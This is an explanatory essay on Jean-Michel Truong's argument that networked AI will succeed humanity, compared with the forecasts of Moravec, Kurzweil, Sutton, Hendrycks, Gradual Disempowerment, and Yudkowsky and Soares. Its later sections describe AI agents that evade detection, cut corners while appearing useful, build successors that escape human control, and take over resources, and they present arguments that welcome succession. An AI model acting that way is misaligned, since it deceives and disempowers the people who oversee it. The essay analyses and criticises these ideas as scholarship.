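# Jean-Michel Truong and the Successor: a French argument that artificial intelligence will replace humanity

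## Truong's career and the novels before the essay

Jean-Michel Truong, born in 1950, is a French novelist and essayist with a background in artificial intelligence. In the 2001 essay *Totalement inhumaine* ("Totally Inhuman"), Truong argued that a new form of intelligence is emerging from the world's computer networks and will supplant humanity. Truong called it *le Successeur*, the Successor. Before the essay, Truong had written a textbook on expert systems, the kind of AI that companies were buying in the 1980s, and two novels, the second of which has the word "successor" in its title.

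Truong comes from Wasselonne, a small town in Alsace, according to *Jean-Michel Truong* in Author Wars, an online bibliography of fiction. LibraryThing's user-edited page *Jean-Michel Truong* lists only schools in nearby Strasbourg. He attended the Collège épiscopal Saint-Étienne, a Catholic school, and then two universities, Louis Pasteur, which taught the sciences and medicine, and Marc Bloch, which taught the humanities, according to the page.

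Truong very probably co-wrote an AI textbook, *Expert systems: Principles and practice* (Bonnet, Haton and Truong-Ngoc, 1988), which Prentice Hall published in English. Its third author is Jean-Michel Truong-Ngoc, and the Author Wars entry gives Truong's legal surname as Truong Ngoc. If they are the same person, Truong was explaining to engineers how to build expert systems about a year before the first novel came out.

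### How an expert system reasons

An expert system is a program that reasons from if-then rules, which somebody has written down from a human specialist's knowledge. Suppose a railway wants one for train doors that refuse to close. Two invented rules are enough to show the principle:

- If the door does not close and its motor draws no current, then the motor's supply circuit is broken.
- If the motor's supply circuit is broken and the fuse is intact, then replace the relay.

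A fitter types in three observations: the door stays open, the motor draws no current, and the fuse is intact. The first two don't match any condition of the second rule. But the first rule fires, and the program adds that rule's conclusion, a broken supply circuit, to its list of facts. Both conditions of the second rule now hold, so the program recommends a new relay. Programmers call this chaining. A program can also chain backwards by starting with the relay as a suspected fault, looking for rules that would confirm it, and asking the fitter only for the facts those rules need.

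Real specialists are seldom so sure, and the best-known way of handling their doubt came from MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford wrote in the 1970s to help doctors identify bacterial infections and choose antibiotics. MYCIN's rules carried a strength, up to 1 for certainty. Say that a clicking noise supports "the relay is worn" with strength 0.7, and that the relay's age supports it with strength 0.5. Adding the two would give 1.2, which is more than certain and makes no sense. MYCIN instead combined two supporting pieces of evidence, of strengths a and b, by the formula

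a + b(1 − a).

The first clue leaves a doubt of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The second removes half of that, so the total is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. The order of the clues does not matter (0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 is also 0.85), and further clues bring the total closer to 1 but never above it. When a rule depended on an uncertain conclusion, MYCIN multiplied their strengths, so a rule of strength 0.8 applied to this 0.85 gives a new conclusion of strength 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. Long chains of guesses therefore grow weaker, as they should.

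The formula treats every clue as independent evidence, even when clues overlap. If the relay clicks *because* it is old, the noise and the age are partly the same fact, and the program has counted it twice. Entering the 0.7 clue a second time under another name would raise the result to 0.91 without any new information. The program cannot detect such overlaps, so whoever writes the rules has to look for them.

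### The French boom and what went wrong

By the time the textbook appeared in English, many people in France were writing rules. Rault's *A survey of French developments in knowledge based systems* gives the fullest contemporary account, covering the situation up to the end of 1987. Rault dates the surge of enthusiasm from October 1981, when the Japanese trade ministry announced its Fifth Generation project, a national programme for a new kind of computer. The Japanese had chosen to build on Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning designed mainly in France, and French industrialists noticed that their own country had a basic tool of AI. Most of the French projects were older than the announcement, though, and state agencies had paid for much of the work.

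The applications on Rault's list were practical and often humble. Électricité de France had a program to process alarms in pressurised-water reactors. The Paris transport operator RATP had one that diagnosed faults in the motors, doors and brakes of its suburban trains. Others scheduled heat treatments in steelworks, assessed credit risks, taught bidding in bridge and controlled production in an Emmental factory. The national agronomic institute had written a system called TOM for tomato diseases, and expected growers to eventually use it through Minitel, the network of small terminals that France Telecom had put into homes and offices. Delivering machine expertise over a public network was already a commercial idea in France well before the web.

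Small companies did much of this with help from the state. One, Cognitech, sold two tools for building expert systems and worked with the Ministry of Defence on a program for settling pensions. A government agency helped it raise capital. The mood was similar abroad. *Les systèmes experts* (Letendre, 1985), a report for the Canadian government, was written partly for investors who might be drawn by the sector's "phenomenal" growth potential.

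Rault's figures suggest that the French market for expert systems was smaller than the enthusiasm for them implied. About 80 French companies were offering tools. A questionnaire sent to 1,000 companies in late 1987 drew 200 answers from users, of whom 30%, or about sixty firms, had developed an expert system or were developing one. The other 800 companies surely included some users, but firms interested in the subject were more likely to answer, so 30% is probably too high for French business as a whole. In a separate survey of banks and other financial firms, only 7% had developed a system. Rault thought that expert systems had "taken off" in France, but on the same page called the range of products "unstable and fragile", and perhaps too wide for the available market. Several suppliers had already merged. State money for research had been falling for two years, and at the start of 1987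 the government had closed the Agence de l'Informatique, which had helped turn many prototypes into products.

The second judgement held up better. According to Fürst's *Histoire de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, expert systems were the AI product that industry could use, but the field still entered a new "winter", a period of lost confidence and funding, at the end of the 1980s. It recovered in the 1990s as computers became common.

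Two of the reasons for the decline lie in the method itself, and the train door example shows both. The first is that it takes a lot of work to extract an expert's knowledge. A good fitter doesn't think in a list of rules, so an engineer has to sit with the fitter for weeks, propose rules, see where they give silly answers, and ask what was missing. Each new rule may interact with all the old ones, so the work gets harder as the system grows. It is also never quite finished, because the railway buys new trains. American practitioners called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

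The second is that the program can give wrong answers in cases its rules don't cover. Suppose a cleaner has knocked the motor's plug loose. The door stays open, the motor draws no current and the fuse is intact, so the program recommends a new relay as confidently as before. A person would see the dangling plug. Adding a rule about plugs would fix this case but not the next one nobody anticipated, because the program has no general knowledge of doors, cables or cleaners. It also can't detect when a case is beyond its competence.

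French researchers knew the limits of the commercial systems. The research topics Rault lists as fashionable at the time include learning techniques, knowledge acquisition, and the management and validation of rule collections, which were roughly what those systems could not do. Cheaper hardware would not have solved these problems. Rault reports that most French developers were already working on microcomputers and workstations.

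People write an expert system's knowledge into it rule by rule, and it stops improving when they stop maintaining it. The Successor, the intelligence described in *Totalement inhumaine*, is supposed to emerge from networks. Whatever Truong took from the 1980s, an argument for the Successor therefore needs a different mechanism from the one the industry was selling then.

### Two novels

Truong's first novel, *Reproduction interdite*, appeared in 1989, while the French expert-systems trade was still in business, and came out as a Presses Pocket paperback in 1990. It is about a different technology, the engineering of human beings, whom others treat as goods. The title conveys much of the idea. It means "reproduction prohibited", the notice that French publishers print on books and pictures to warn off copyists, and in French as in English "reproduction" also means having offspring. Both senses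 apply when the notice is put on a person. Whoever holds the rights may copy the person or forbid others to, and also decides whether the person may have children. The person holds none of these rights, just as a book does not own its copyright.

This premise is far from machine succession, in which artificial intelligence replaces humanity as the dominant form of intelligence, because the beings in question are human and the wrong is one that people do to them. Still, it removes the assumption that being human guarantees a fixed place above manufactured things, which the later argument also has to remove. Truong returned to the book long after the essay, and Gallimard published the revised text of *Reproduction interdite* in 2015.

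The Paris publisher Denoël published Truong's second novel, *Le successeur de pierre*, in 1999, ten years after his first, and the web had arrived in the meantime. The 542-page book deals with how new information and communication technologies help bring about the posthuman, meaning beings or a world that come after humanity as it is now. In the novel, bodies, identities and the capacity to act emerge from the way people and technologies are entangled, a departure from the familiar picture of a mind that sits inside a body and uses tools. "Emerge" here means that the whole comes to have properties that none of its parts has alone and that nobody designed into it.

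The title, *Le Successeur de pierre*, is a pun that does not translate into English. *Pierre* is French for "stone" and also for "Peter". Catholics call the pope *le successeur de Pierre*, the successor of Peter, because they regard the apostle as the first pope. The same pun appears in the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus tells Peter that he is the rock on which the church will stand. Truong's title sounds the same as the pope's, but the lowercase *p* changes its meaning to a successor made of stone. Stone is apt because manufacturers make computer chips from silicon, which they refine from quartz.

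The two readings conflict in a way that bears on the essay. A pope takes over an office from another man, and the line continues as long as there are men to fill it, whereas a successor of stone would inherit from the whole line and end it. This would count as succession rather than just extinction only if something passed from the old holder to the new one, as the office passes from pope to pope. Anyone proposing a theory of a Successor has to explain what passes to an heir that has neither human flesh nor human parents.

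By 1999, Truong's fiction contained two ideas that became part of his later thesis, a successor not made of flesh and computer networks that might produce something nobody planned. As a novelist, he could assume both and explore what followed. Two years later, in *Totalement inhumaine*, he dropped the word "stone", kept "Successor" with a capital letter, and presented the idea as a claim about the actual future.

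## The argument of "Totalement inhumaine", premise by premise

In Truong's essay, the Successor inherits consciousness from humanity. Lambert (2009), in *La version française de l'imaginaire posthumain*, quotes Truong's definition of the Successor as a new form of life that could take over from man as the "habitacle de la conscience". *Habitacle* is an old word for a dwelling, and in modern French it means a cockpit or the passenger compartment of a car. On this picture, humanity is a vehicle for consciousness, which can move to another one.

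Truong defines the Successor as whatever takes humanity's place, and leaves open how it is built. Taken alone, the definition would admit even an animal, if it were intelligent enough. It still excludes some familiar candidates. A robot is one machine with one body, whereas a form of life has many members and survives the loss of any one of them. A single supercomputer has an owner who can switch it off, while the intelligence Truong expected would arise among programs spread over a great many machines. A human with implants or edited genes would still belong to the human line, so consciousness would not have moved.

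Truong defines the Successor as a form of life that inherits from humanity, which doesn't require it to rule over anyone. Lambert blurs this definition a little by treating the Successor both as the "Singularity", the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, and as the coming domination of our species by AI.

Together with the essay's last pages and an interview from late 2001, the definition yields an argument with five premises.

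### 1. Consciousness can live in something other than a human being

The substrate of a mind or a form of life is the material it runs on. Ours is mostly neurons, and the premise is that silicon would work as well. In a well-known argument for this, surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that receives and sends the same signals at the same moments. The neighbouring neurons behave as before, and so does the patient. The surgeons then replace the other neurons one by one. After about 86 billion operations, the skull contains only chips, but the patient still describes the taste of coffee in the same words. Anyone who thinks the patient is no longer conscious has to explain when consciousness ended, and it is hard to pick out a particular neuron whose replacement ended it.

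I find this argument hard to dismiss, but it assumes that only a neuron's signals matter, which is the point in dispute. A computer can simulate a storm without making anything wet. The argument also proves less than Truong needs. The patient's chips copy a working human brain part by part, whereas software that grew up on a network would have no such wiring, so the patient could be conscious even if the network were not. Some critics reject the premise at an earlier stage. Gorz (2003), for example, holds in *… Ou vers une civilisation posthumaine* that even intelligence needs a living body.

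Truong's definition of the Successor requires life and consciousness but doesn't mention intelligence. If networked programs ran the factories, won every argument and outlasted us but felt nothing, they would have replaced humanity, yet they would not be a Successor in Truong's sense because they would not be conscious. An observer could not easily tell them from conscious programs, since either kind might talk about its feelings. The next three premises concern evolution and ability, and none of them gives a reason to think that the programs replacing us would be conscious.

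### 2. Copying makes programs evolve

In 2001 Truong gave an interview to *Epok*, the magazine of the French retail chain Fnac. *Une vision génétique de l'open source* (lepoulpe, 2001), a post on a French website about free software, summarised the interview and quoted one answer. According to the summary, Truong expected humanity's tools to overtake it soon, in particular because programs exchange "genetic" material.

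The biological vocabulary fits software fairly well. A replicator is anything that copies itself, or that others copy, with variations that lead some versions to leave more copies than the rest. Users copy programs, programmers alter them, and some versions spread further than others without anyone having to intend the overall result.

An invented example shows how far this goes. Programs A and B start with 1,000 installations each. Copying adds 10% a month to A and 12% a month to B, so after t months B's share of the total is

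1.12^t / (1.10^t + 1.12^t).

After 60 months, A has about 304,000 installations and B about 898,000, or 75% of the total. Each user had their own reasons for copying one or the other, and selection favored B without any of them needing to intend that result.

A has lost share but grown three-hundredfold, so it hasn't yet been displaced. Now suppose that there are only a million machines, each with room for one program, and that the shares change as before. A falls from 500,000 installations to about 253,000 in the same five years. A shrinks in this second version because machines are scarce. B takes machines that A would otherwise occupy, but it does nothing to the people who copy it. Humans would end up in A's position only if they had to compete with programs for something scarce that both need, such as electricity, land or paid work. That may happen, but we can't tell from the copying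 rates whether it will.

They also don't show that B is clever, since it might be cheaper or come installed on new computers. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built a system called Tierra that let programs evolve without any users. Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and released it into the memory of a simulated computer that made occasional copying errors and deleted old programs when space ran out. Soon the memory contained parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost the copying routine and used their neighbours' instead. This was real evolution, and nobody had designed the parasites. But a short program copies faster than a long one, and Tierra produced nothing that most people would call intelligent.

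A defender of Truong can reply that the market is a different environment from Tierra, because users copy what is useful to them and cleverness is useful. That seems right to me, but it makes the process closer to breeding than to natural selection. Farmers have bred wheat for about ten thousand years, and it now covers more land than any other crop, but most of it would disappear if they stopped sowing.

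Some software can reproduce without human help, at least for a while. In July 2001 a self-copying program called Code Red began to spread between web servers. It spread slowly at first because its author had made a mistake that caused every copy to try the same list of addresses. Then a corrected version appeared and infected about 359,000 computers in less than fourteen hours. Both versions copied themselves, but a programmer almost certainly made the correction that sped up the spread.

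### 3. Programs evolve faster when they can exchange parts

The answer that lepoulpe quotes is about Microsoft, whose Windows then ran on more than nine in ten personal computers. Truong said that a dominant program limits the evolution of the others. But he expected free software to break that dominance, because Linux "est capable d'échanger ses mutations avec d'autres" (can exchange its mutations with others). He added that genetics had shown the sexual model to be superior to the asexual one.

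The comparison between open-source software and sexual reproduction has some basis. Microsoft kept the source code of Windows secret, so only Microsoft could reuse an improvement made there. The licence of Linux lets anyone read the code, change it and pass it on, so a programmer can take a good piece from one program and put it into another. Suppose the programmers of each of ten programs find one improvement a year. After five years, each program has five improvements if they all keep their work secret, but fifty if they share everything and the pieces fit together. Biologists explain sex in much the same way. Two useful mutations that arise in different animals can be combined in a shared descendant, whereas in an asexual species both must arise in the same lineage.

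Exchange also eases a difficulty in the example of A and B. As B takes over the machines, selection has less variety to work on, which is roughly Truong's complaint about a dominant program. If programmers can move code between the two, a good piece of A survives inside B.

Calling sexual reproduction "superior" overstates the biology. An asexual female has only daughters, all of which can bear young, while about half the offspring of a sexual pair are males, which cannot. Other things being equal, the asexual line grows twice as fast. Sex tends to make up for this disadvantage where conditions keep changing, as they do in the software business.

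Truong's answer has done well as a forecast about that business. Linux runs most web servers and, inside Android, most smartphones, though Windows kept the office desktop. Engineers have even crossbred AI models in a nearly literal sense. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI used an evolutionary search to merge a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics. The merged model solved about half of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, while the best of the three original models solved fewer than a third.

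In both cases, however, people arranged the mating. Linux maintainers review proposed changes and reject many of them, and Sakana's researchers chose the parents and the test. Somebody also has to pay for the machines and the electricity, which the argument can largely explain by competition between companies. Many Linux developers work for competing firms that would rather share a system than depend on a rival's. A company that declines to automate a task may also find that its competitors do it for less. Each firm therefore has a reason to contribute to the network even if none wants the eventual result.

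I think this is the most persuasive part of the argument, because it explains how people could keep building something few of them would have voted for. But it doesn't make the outcome certain. Competition also drove companies to buy expert systems in the 1980s, and the funding ended when the programs disappointed, because firms invest in a technology only as long as it is profitable.

### 4. What evolves in this way will soon overtake the people who made it

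"Overtake" can mean that programs do a task better than people, or that they can carry on without people. The pocket calculator overtook people at long division without threatening to replace humanity. AI programs now beat human specialists at a widening range of mental work, which matters much more, but succession requires that they be able to carry on without us. To do that, a network would have to get its chips manufactured, its power stations repaired and its code improved without anyone's consent.

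Truong's mechanism has come closest to working on AI itself in the improvement of code. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores each variant with an automatic test, and uses the best ones to produce the next round. It found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. It also sped up part of the code that Google uses to train Gemini, the language model that proposed the changes, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%.

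So AI can improve the process that makes AI. In AlphaEvolve's case the gain was small, and engineers chose the problems and wrote the tests. The tests matter most here because they determine which variants survive. As long as people write the tests, the surviving variants will suit those people, or at least score well on their tests, which is not always the same thing. Truong's conclusion would follow more easily if people gradually stopped writing or checking the tests. Later work on gradual disempowerment treats this as a serious possibility.

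Most recent progress in AI, however, came about differently. When engineers train a neural network, the training program calculates which way to adjust each of billions of numbers to reduce the error, whereas evolution tries variants blindly. If machines do overtake humanity, it may well be through this kind of training. Truong would then have been right about the outcome, but the genetic argument would explain little of how it came about.

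The forecast is also hard to score because lepoulpe's wording, "d'ici peu" ("before long"), sets no date by which Truong could be called wrong. A quarter of a century has passed since then, which is a long time for a magazine's "before long" but very short compared with the history of a species.

### 5. What humans do next will justify the hope placed in the Successor

In the passages Lambert quotes, the essay ends with the "désintégration de l'humanité" (disintegration of humanity). Truong compares a coming shock to the collisions physicists use to study matter. He says the shock and the abominations that follow will expose the ultimate nature of "la matière humaine" (human matter) and so justify, by contrast, the immense hope placed in "la figure totalement inhumaine du Successeur" (the totally inhuman figure of the Successor). The essay's title recurs in this phrase, where it is feminine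 to agree with *figure*. Truong uses "totally inhuman", normally an accusation of cruelty, as a recommendation, because a being with nothing human in it has no part in what humans are about to do.

The crimes in this passage lie in the future, but Truong evokes those of the twentieth century elsewhere. Lambert points out that *Reproduction interdite* explicitly likens a factory for human clones in Alsace to the concentration camps, and ends with the systematic slaughter of the clones. Lambert describes the close of *Totalement inhumaine* as anti-humanist pessimism, which is accurate about its view of people but understates its hope. Truong's word for hope is *espérance*, which is also the French name for the Christian virtue grouped with faith and charity.

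Truong's reasoning is weaker than his rhetoric. He asks readers to place their hope now because of abominations that have not happened yet. He uses this forecast as evidence, so he gives anyone who doubts it no reason to share the hope.

The comparison with physics is also weaker than it seems. Much of what comes out of a particle collision did not exist beforehand, because the energy of the collision turns into new particles. The Higgs boson, which physicists found by colliding protons, is more than 130 times as heavy as a proton. By the same analogy, a catastrophe might produce behaviour in people rather than reveal what they had been all along. If catastrophes do reveal human nature, the rescuers' behaviour has to count too, and sociologists who study earthquakes and floods have repeatedly found that most survivors help one another.

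The phrase "by contrast" also requires some knowledge of both sides. Even if the worst is true of human beings, it doesn't follow that the Successor would behave any better. Truong's own mechanism gives little reason to think it would, because selection favours whatever spreads. The programs in Tierra were totally inhuman too, and some of them were parasites. Something without human hatred may also lack human pity, and if it isn't conscious either, it couldn't benefit from its own good fortune.

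None of this counts against the forecast. Someone could expect machines to replace humanity and regard that as the worst thing that could happen, or think the forecast mistaken and still believe that a conscious, gentler heir would be welcome. The hope has practical consequences only if the outcome is still open. On the first four premises it is, because people do the copying and merging, pay the bills and write the tests, and they could refuse, though those who share Truong's hope have less reason to do so.

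## How the Successor differs from other forecasts of machine succession

Truong places his hope in the Successor because he believes it will have nothing human in it. Others who welcome machine succession usually do so because they expect the machines to take after us.

### The machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec set out the best-known forecast of machine succession in *Mind Children* (1988). He borrowed its mechanism from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first replicators were crystals of clay. On this theory, crystals that held certain carbon molecules copied themselves better, and the molecules gradually took over carrying information until life no longer needed the clay. Moravec thought that culture was now doing to DNA what DNA had done to clay. People pass on a great deal through language and books that isn't in their genes, and machines able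 to hold and extend this inheritance could eventually do without people. The clay theory has little direct evidence, but it shows how something that helps a replicator copy itself could come to replace it without conflict.

In *Robot* (1999), Moravec added a timetable in which robots become about as clever as lizards around 2010, mice around 2020, monkeys around 2030 and humans around 2040. The last date also appears in Elon University's *Superhumanism*, a set of extracts from a 1995 interview. In the interview, Moravec says that robots will be a continuation of us, and will no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

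In Moravec's forecast, humanity, the parent, does well only for a while. At first people live like pensioners, served by robots whose employers obey human laws. Some companies move their research into space, and when one of them goes bankrupt, its robots carry on without an owner. Moravec calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", which turns whatever material it finds into more machines. He doubts that humanity would last long in the competition that follows, which makes it unlike human parents, who usually die of old age.

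The bankruptcy in Moravec's story supplies a step missing from the genetic argument for the Successor. As long as users choose which programs to copy, software evolves like wheat, under the care of a breeder. Nobody chooses among Moravec's abandoned robots, but they still have the factory, so selection now favours machines that survive, whether or not they are useful to anyone. People could also step in earlier by writing the laws for robot-run companies, which Moravec thought would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

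The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to become the machines. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *Des ordinateurs intelligents...et conscients*, a discussion of Kurzweil for the French journal *Futuribles*, Blanc highlights the prospect of computers competing directly with people, who meanwhile learn to "remake" themselves. Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029 and, in a 2005 book, the Singularity for 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he predicts that tiny robots in the brain will link it to computers during the 2030s and that this merger will multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

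Such people would not be a Successor in Truong's sense, but the difference shrinks if we take the millionfold figure literally. Once computers do all but a millionth of someone's thinking, the brain's death removes only that millionth of the mind. What remains differs from a Successor mainly in remembering a human childhood, and Kurzweil counts it as the person's survival. He also expects human-level machines sixteen years before the full merger, and nothing in his forecast rules out machines succeeding humans in that time.

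Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by trial and reward), comes closest to Truong in defending succession outright. In his 2023 talk "AI Succession", Sutton urged people to prepare for it rather than resist it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that he thought succession inevitable for four reasons: no authority can make humanity act as one, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time.

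The last reason is doubtful as a general rule, since the cleverest people don't run most countries. The first is stronger, but people have refused a technology without needing a world government. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep, although Truong imagined a factory for it in his first novel. But AI offers far more profit than cloning people does.

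In Truong's account, programs move beyond their makers by replicating. Sutton instead sees a shift from replication to design, because animals copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people build AI and can change it on purpose.

These resemblances don't show that Truong took anything from Moravec or Kurzweil. The general idea was circulating widely, so he could have met it elsewhere. A year before his essay, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) wrote in *One Half a Manifesto* that many of his friends and colleagues believed in some version of a coming takeover by computers. He listed among their shared beliefs the idea that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity. The resemblances also don't show that the later authors, who wrote in English, had read Truong.

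### Selection without the hope

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, starts from nearly the same biology as Truong but is alarmed by where it leads. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection. They vary, because companies build many different ones. Later systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code and data from the last version. Some spread more than others, because customers prefer them. One of his examples is a defeat for Microsoft of the kind Truong expected. Internet Explorer came with Windows but still lost to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft's replacement for it uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

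Hendrycks then argues that the AI systems that spread will be selfish ones. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an organism or program at the expense of others, whatever the intention. For example, the lancet liver fluke bears no ill will towards the ant it infects, but it makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal swallows them both and becomes the fluke's next host. Similarly, a company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its own agent never to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to earn more, and others will copy it.

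How much this matters depends on what happens during the copying. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general formula for evolution that makes no mention of genes:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between a copy and its original. The first term measures selection and the second measures changes made in copying.

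Suppose that half of all AI agents cut corners (z = 1) and half don't (z = 0), and that an honest agent leaves one copy while a corner-cutter leaves 1.2. The first term is 0.05/1.1, so the corner-cutters' share rises from 50% to about 54.5%. If engineers find and repair one in ten of the corner-cutting copies, the second term becomes −0.06/1.1, and the share falls to about 49% instead. If this repeats every generation, the share settles at 40%. To get rid of corner-cutting, the engineers have to repair at least one in six of these copies.

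The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people keep up the repairs, not just on selection for bad behaviour. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect they won't. An agent that only appears useful sells as well as one that is, until somebody notices. After months without a visible error, companies will save money by checking less. Eventually AI systems may develop the next generation themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts it as selfish behaviour when AIs help to build more intelligent successors that humans find harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. In the example, this means that the repair rate falls while the advantage of cutting corners grows.

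Truong's mechanism leads to the same outcome, but Truong presents the inhuman heir as a relief from human cruelty, while Hendrycks expects it to behave more like the fluke. Hendrycks also wants to prevent the succession. His remedies include better-designed motives for AI agents, limits on what they may do, and institutions that reward cooperation. He thinks unprecedented global coordination could even end the competition that selection depends on.

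### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, assumes less about the machines. AI only has to do most of what people do, better or more cheaply. It need not be conscious, selfish or cleverer than everyone. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because voters and customers demanded it and partly because these systems could not run without people. In its account, automation would end that dependence on people and then weaken the influence of voters and customers.

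For example, in an imaginary country, wages make up 60 of every 100 euros of income, and the owners of land, shares and machines receive the other 40. If AI raises total income tenfold, to 1,000 euros, while halving wages to 30, the workers' share drops from 60% to 3%. A business that ignored workers as customers used to give up more than half of its possible sales, and now gives up about 3%. Land and electricity go to the highest bidder, which may well be the operator of a data centre.

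The same arithmetic applies to the state. With a flat tax of 30%, it used to collect 18 of its 30 euros from wages, and now it collects 9 of 300. A general strike that would once have ruined the government now costs it 3% of its revenue. The state also needs fewer human clerks, police officers and soldiers, so its leaders have less to fear if citizens refuse to serve and less to gain from keeping them healthy and educated.

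Culture has also depended on people, because every story or custom needed human minds to pass it on. One that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them, though sometimes only after doing great harm. When AI systems write much of what people read, and other AI systems read and answer it, an idea can spread without being good for any person. People who spend their evenings talking to an AI may also know fewer neighbours to organise with.

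Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse, without anyone having to seize power. Companies that no longer need workers can still pay lobbyists, a state that no longer depends on taxpayers has less reason to resist them, and a culture written largely by AI can make the arrangement look normal.

Obedient AI would serve whoever owns the machines that earn the other 970 euros, but the owners' control may not last. An owner who insists on approving every decision will lose money to one who doesn't, and property is safe only while a state protects it. The outcome also depends heavily on how many people own the machines and what kind of state exists when the money arrives. Norway became rich from oil and its government stayed accountable to its citizens, probably because the country was already a settled democracy when drilling began. Many countries where autocrats got the oil first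 have done worse. This suggests acting early, and Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence over each system so that people can notice its decline while they can still reverse it.

Their account adds detail to the economic side of Truong's, but it describes no heir to humanity. People lose their influence to a set of arrangements that may include nobody who could carry consciousness on.

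### A cause inside the machine

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that one sufficiently capable system is enough to wipe out humanity, without a population of competing programs. They attribute the danger to the way developers train it. Many different goals could produce the same high score in training, and nobody can yet reliably tell which of them the system has acquired.

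Yudkowsky and Soares also use evolution, but as an analogy for training. Natural selection favored traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants, including a taste for sugar, which led them to ripe fruit. People later invented calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy the taste but don't provide the energy that made it useful. Similarly, an AI trained to please users might acquire a different goal that pleasing users happened to serve, and later find a way to achieve it without them. Sutton's word "design" therefore seems optimistic, since developers design the training but are often surprised by the system it produces.

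This heir would be as inhuman as Truong could wish, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider a disaster. It would take the planet's matter and energy for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares also differ from Hendrycks, who worries that a careful developer will lose to a careless one. They think the careful developer doesn't know how to make a safe superintelligence either. They therefore call for an international halt so strict that running more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, a number that fits in a single server, would require supervision.

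El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, call this reasoning speculative. They object that no existing architecture shows an autonomous ability to improve itself, and that our failure to understand a network doesn't prove it has its own strategy. The first objection was already too simple in October 2025, because AlphaEvolve had sped up the training of its own language model, although engineers chose the task. The second is fair, but our failure to understand a network also gives no assurance that its goals are harmless. Their scepticism is also inconsistent, since they warn that humanity might die out through an intelligence that was merely indifferent to it, which is close to the conclusion they call speculative.

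The forecasts agree more about the outcome than about its cause or its value:

| | What takes over | What drives it | What becomes of people | Is it good? | Can people prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong | Conscious life in computer networks | Programs that copy and exchange parts | Humanity disintegrates | Yes, because the heir is not human | Truong expects it, but the mechanism needs human help |
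| Moravec | Robots | Competition, then selection among ownerless machines | Comfortable retirement, then probably extinction | Yes, because robots are our children | Laws can shape it, at least for a while |
| Kurzweil | People merged with machines | Exponential growth in computing | Their minds expand | Yes | He sees no need to |
| Sutton | Designed AI, or people enhanced by it | Growing understanding of intelligence | They lose first place | Yes, on the whole | No |
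| Hendrycks | Selfish AI agents | Selection under commercial and military competition | They lose control of their future | No | Yes, with enough coordination |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Economies, cultures and states that run on AI | Many small replacements of human work and decisions | They lose influence, and perhaps their livelihoods | No | Perhaps, if they act early |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence with its own goals | Training that nobody can aim precisely | They die | No | Yes, by an international halt |

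### Doubts about the takeover

Lanier objected to a step Truong would soon rely on, the evolution of software. He argued that evolution is good at improving what exists but bad at strategy, and has produced feet, fins and claws but never a wheel. He also argued that fast change tends to be shallow. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug, for example, but would need a very long time to become owls. More than a decade of work on evolving programs had produced some impressive isolated results but nothing that improved software in general.

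Lanier also did not think that faster hardware would help. Indexing the files on his laptop had taken an hour in 1990 and took all night in 2000, because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Truong had high hopes for Linux, while Lanier was dismayed that the great hope of computing was a renamed version of the Unix he had hated in the seventies. He expected "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would maintain computers, if hardware kept improving and software didn't.

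The objection to evolved software has held up better than the forecast, since today's leading AI systems come mainly from training. But these systems are far from mediocre. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

Lanier also objected that people are poor judges of minds unlike their own, a problem that better software doesn't solve. He offered dog shows as evidence. He added that people sometimes make a machine look clever by lowering themselves, and mentioned Americans who borrowed money they didn't need to improve the credit ratings that programs calculated for them. Truong's hope that the Successor will be better than us requires the kind of judgement Lanier thought people make badly. The borrowers' willingness to change their behaviour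 to suit a program was also an early and minor case of what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

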